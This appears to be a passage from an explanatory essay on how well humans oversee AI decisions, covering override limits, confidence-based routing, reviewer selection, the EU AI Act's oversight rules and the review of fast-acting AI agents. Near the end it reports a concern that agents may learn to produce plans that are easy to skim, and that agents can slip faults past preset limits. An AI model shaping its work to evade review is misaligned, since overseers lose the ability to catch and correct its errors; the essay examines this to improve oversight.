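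Planting known errors among the model's outputs would reveal some of those accepted errors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes tracking how many planted errors each reviewer catches over time. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest giving reviewers a break or retraining when they miss planted errors. Both are untested proposals. An organisation would also need to include outputs it knows to be right, or reviewers could score perfectly by rejecting everything.

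### Limits and required reasons

An organisation could allow each reviewer only a certain number of overrides, so that she saves them for her strongest cases. This should lower *a* more than *h*, provided she can tell which cases are strongest. In this invented example, a model is right in 800 of 1,000 cases:

| | Errors corrected | Right answers overturned | Final correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
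| 200 overrides, no limit | 80 | 120 | 760 |
| Limit of 50, chosen at random from the 200 | 20 | 30 | 790 |
| Limit of 50, the strongest cases | 35 | 15 | 820 |

The limit helps in both cases, but the reviewer beats the model only if she can rank her own overrides. The clinicians in Leli and Filskov's study were poor at this, since their confidence was only weakly related to their accuracy. If the model broke down, as the heart-sound AI did, a limit would do great harm because reviewers would run out of overrides when they needed more. Managers could inspect the model whenever a reviewer uses up her overrides.

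Better evidence supports limiting the size of each change people make to a model's output, but mostly as a way to get them to use the model. These limits can also block large corrections like those that helped most in Fildes and Goodwin's research.

Requiring people to give a reason should discourage overrides based on a vague feeling. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* describes a proposed system for reading prostate scans in which a user who doubts an output would refer the case to a radiologist and record why. But if only overrides need a reason, accepting the model's answer is easier even when it is wrong, so *h* may fall along with *a*.

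The wording of the requirement probably matters too. In Kentucky, "flight risk" was a sufficient reason. A stricter version could require a specific, checkable fact that the model doesn't use, although people could still cite a true but irrelevant one to justify what they already wanted to do.

### Sending people fewer cases

A reviewer can also do better if she sees only the cases where the model is most likely to be wrong. Suppose a model is right in 950 of 1,000 cases, and the 100 cases where it is least confident contain 30 of its 50 errors. A reviewer corrects 60% of the errors she sees and overturns 10% of the right answers:

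| | Errors corrected | Right answers overturned | Final correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews all 1,000 cases | 30 | 95 | 885 |
| Reviews the 100 least certain | 18 | 7 | 961 |

Her *h*/*a* ratio is 6 in both rows, far below the 19 she would need across all cases but well above the 2.3 she needs where the model is right only 70% of the time. Routing raises accuracy here by preventing false alarms, but 20 errors go unreviewed.

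The proposed prostate system would send uncertain scans to manual review in this way. The closest approach that has been tested is the warning about unusual apartments.

Routing by confidence fails when a model gives wrong answers with high confidence, which a malfunction can make common. Random checks would help catch these errors. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes a proposal by a scholar named Price that experts audit random samples of a medical AI's work over time. If a hospital compared 50 outputs a week with confirmed diagnoses, it would expect about 2 errors from an AI that was 96% accurate and about 20 if its accuracy fell to 60%. Most physicians in the heart-sound trial missed a decline of that size. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers are better placed than busy physicians to detect malfunctions.

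### Choosing reviewers by skill

Police forces and other users of facial recognition often have a person check the matches an algorithm proposes, but people differ greatly in how well they can tell faces apart. CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026) reports that David Dobolyi and his colleagues gave nearly 4,000 people a standard face-recognition test and compared their judgments of facial similarity with those of six algorithms. Those who scored highest on the test agreed with the algorithms most.

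Dobolyi concludes that organisations should measure how good their reviewers are, which is sensible because an average reviewer may be worse at the task than the algorithm. But the study measured agreement, not how many false matches people caught. A reviewer whose judgements resemble the algorithm's may confuse the same people, so she could be right about 95% of all pairs and still correct none of the algorithm's errors.

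A better selection test would mix true matches with false ones that the algorithm actually proposed, and score *h* and *a* separately. The bail study gives some reason to expect such a test to work, because the differences between better and worse judges persisted.

### What the law assumes

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight compulsory for AI systems it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, developers must enable overseers to understand the system's capacities and limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. Overseers must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output too readily. For remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. National or EU law can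 waive this requirement for police and border authorities.

If two people each reject 60% of false matches and 10% of true ones, and their mistakes are unrelated, requiring both to confirm a match blocks 84% of false matches and 19% of true ones. If the same lookalikes fool both people, the second check adds much less.

These duties don't apply yet. They start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit decisions, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, amended the original law after delays in preparing technical standards. It also replaced a general duty to ensure that staff understand AI with a weaker duty to support their learning. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) notes that Article 26 separately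 requires organisations to give oversight of high-risk systems to competent, trained people with enough authority.

Article 14 requires effective oversight but doesn't specify how many errors overseers have to catch. The physicians in the heart-sound trial already had much of what the article requires. They knew how the AI had performed in validation and what data its developers had trained it on, and they could override any of its answers. Most still failed to notice that the AI was breaking down.

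Making overseers aware of automation bias may not be enough either. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law focuses on developers and doesn't adequately address how design and working conditions cause the bias. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* cites a study of 40 clinicians reading knee scans, in which the bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with an AI's help, so eliminating it would still leave many errors.

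*The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities, recommends "explainability dashboards" to reduce automation bias. The experiments with heatmaps give little reason to expect this to work.

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. Green writes that most research suggests people can't reliably perform the oversight these policies describe. He argues that the policies therefore make faulty algorithms look safe and let agencies and software vendors shift the blame onto junior staff.

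Green wants agencies to justify an algorithm in writing before they adopt it, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and then to submit the justification for public review and approval. Without that evidence, they shouldn't use the algorithm in the decision. This burden of proof seems reasonable. Some overseers succeed, including the hotline workers in Allegheny County who rejected many faulty scores, but an agency can't assume that its own staff will do the same.

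Defenders of human oversight can reply that it has purposes besides accuracy. Somebody should be answerable for a decision, and the person affected should be able to contest it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a ration shop that used Aadhaar, India's biometric identity system. When the system led to someone being denied food, no identifiable person bore effective responsibility. A clerk with the authority to hand over the food could have helped, even if she matched fingerprints less accurately than the system did.

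Letting people contest decisions can also improve accuracy, because they often know facts about their own cases that a model lacks. An applicant who is refused a loan because of somebody else's debts knows the debts aren't theirs and has a strong motive to say so. But applicants rarely complain about a loan they shouldn't have got, so appeals mostly correct wrongful refusals.

Accountability is a good reason to give someone authority over a decision, but it doesn't show that the person can catch errors. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) warns that overseers can end up responsible for outcomes they couldn't effectively influence. For example, making a doctor responsible for an AI's mistakes protects few patients if she has ten seconds to check each scan.

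### Agents that act faster than people can review

An AI agent carries out many steps in a row with little human involvement. A coding agent may read files, run commands and change a program, stopping occasionally to ask its user for approval. Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents produce more than people can meaningfully review, and that users who face constant requests stop paying attention to what they approve. Even experienced developers take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will follow its plan or that code is correct because it passes its tests.

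If an agent proposes 120 actions an hour and a competent reviewer needs two minutes for each, every hour of the agent's work requires four hours of review. An explanation would have to cut each review to 30 seconds for the reviewer to keep up.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes that when a decision has to happen faster than a competent person can review it, the organisation should set limits on the agent in advance instead of asking for approval each time. It might let the agent edit files in one folder, for example, but not delete records or spend money. People then apply their judgment once, to the limits, much as the pneumonia researchers could correct a whole term in their model instead of checking every patient.

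The other procedures also have to change for agents. People who judged first would have to do much of the agent's work themselves, so Mitchell and colleagues suggest saving human attention for consequential actions. They also propose letting the agent finish a unit of work before showing a person the related changes together, and having software check whatever doesn't need human judgment. People may then need to pay more attention to an irreversible step the agent is confident about than to an uncertain one that is easy to undo.

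Records of approvals can reveal when oversight has stopped working. If 2% of an agent's actions are faulty and a reviewer approves 500 in a row, she has almost certainly missed some. On average, ten of the 500 would be faulty, and if faults are independent, the chance that none were is less than one in 20,000. But Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is workplace surveillance and that managers could misuse the data to judge performance.

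Reviewers may also lose the skills they need. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation" in which operators get less practice as a system does more, so they are less prepared when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks, rotation between tasks, and regular practice without AI. They also warn that agents trained on the approvals of tired users may learn to produce plans that are easy to skim.

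These remedies are proposals, and most experiments are a poor guide to how well they would work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that research on oversight has mostly used controlled and often artificial checking tasks. Preset limits block only the actions that somebody thought to forbid, so an agent can still introduce a serious fault while editing a file it has permission to change. A person may then have to find that fault among hundreds of harmless edits.
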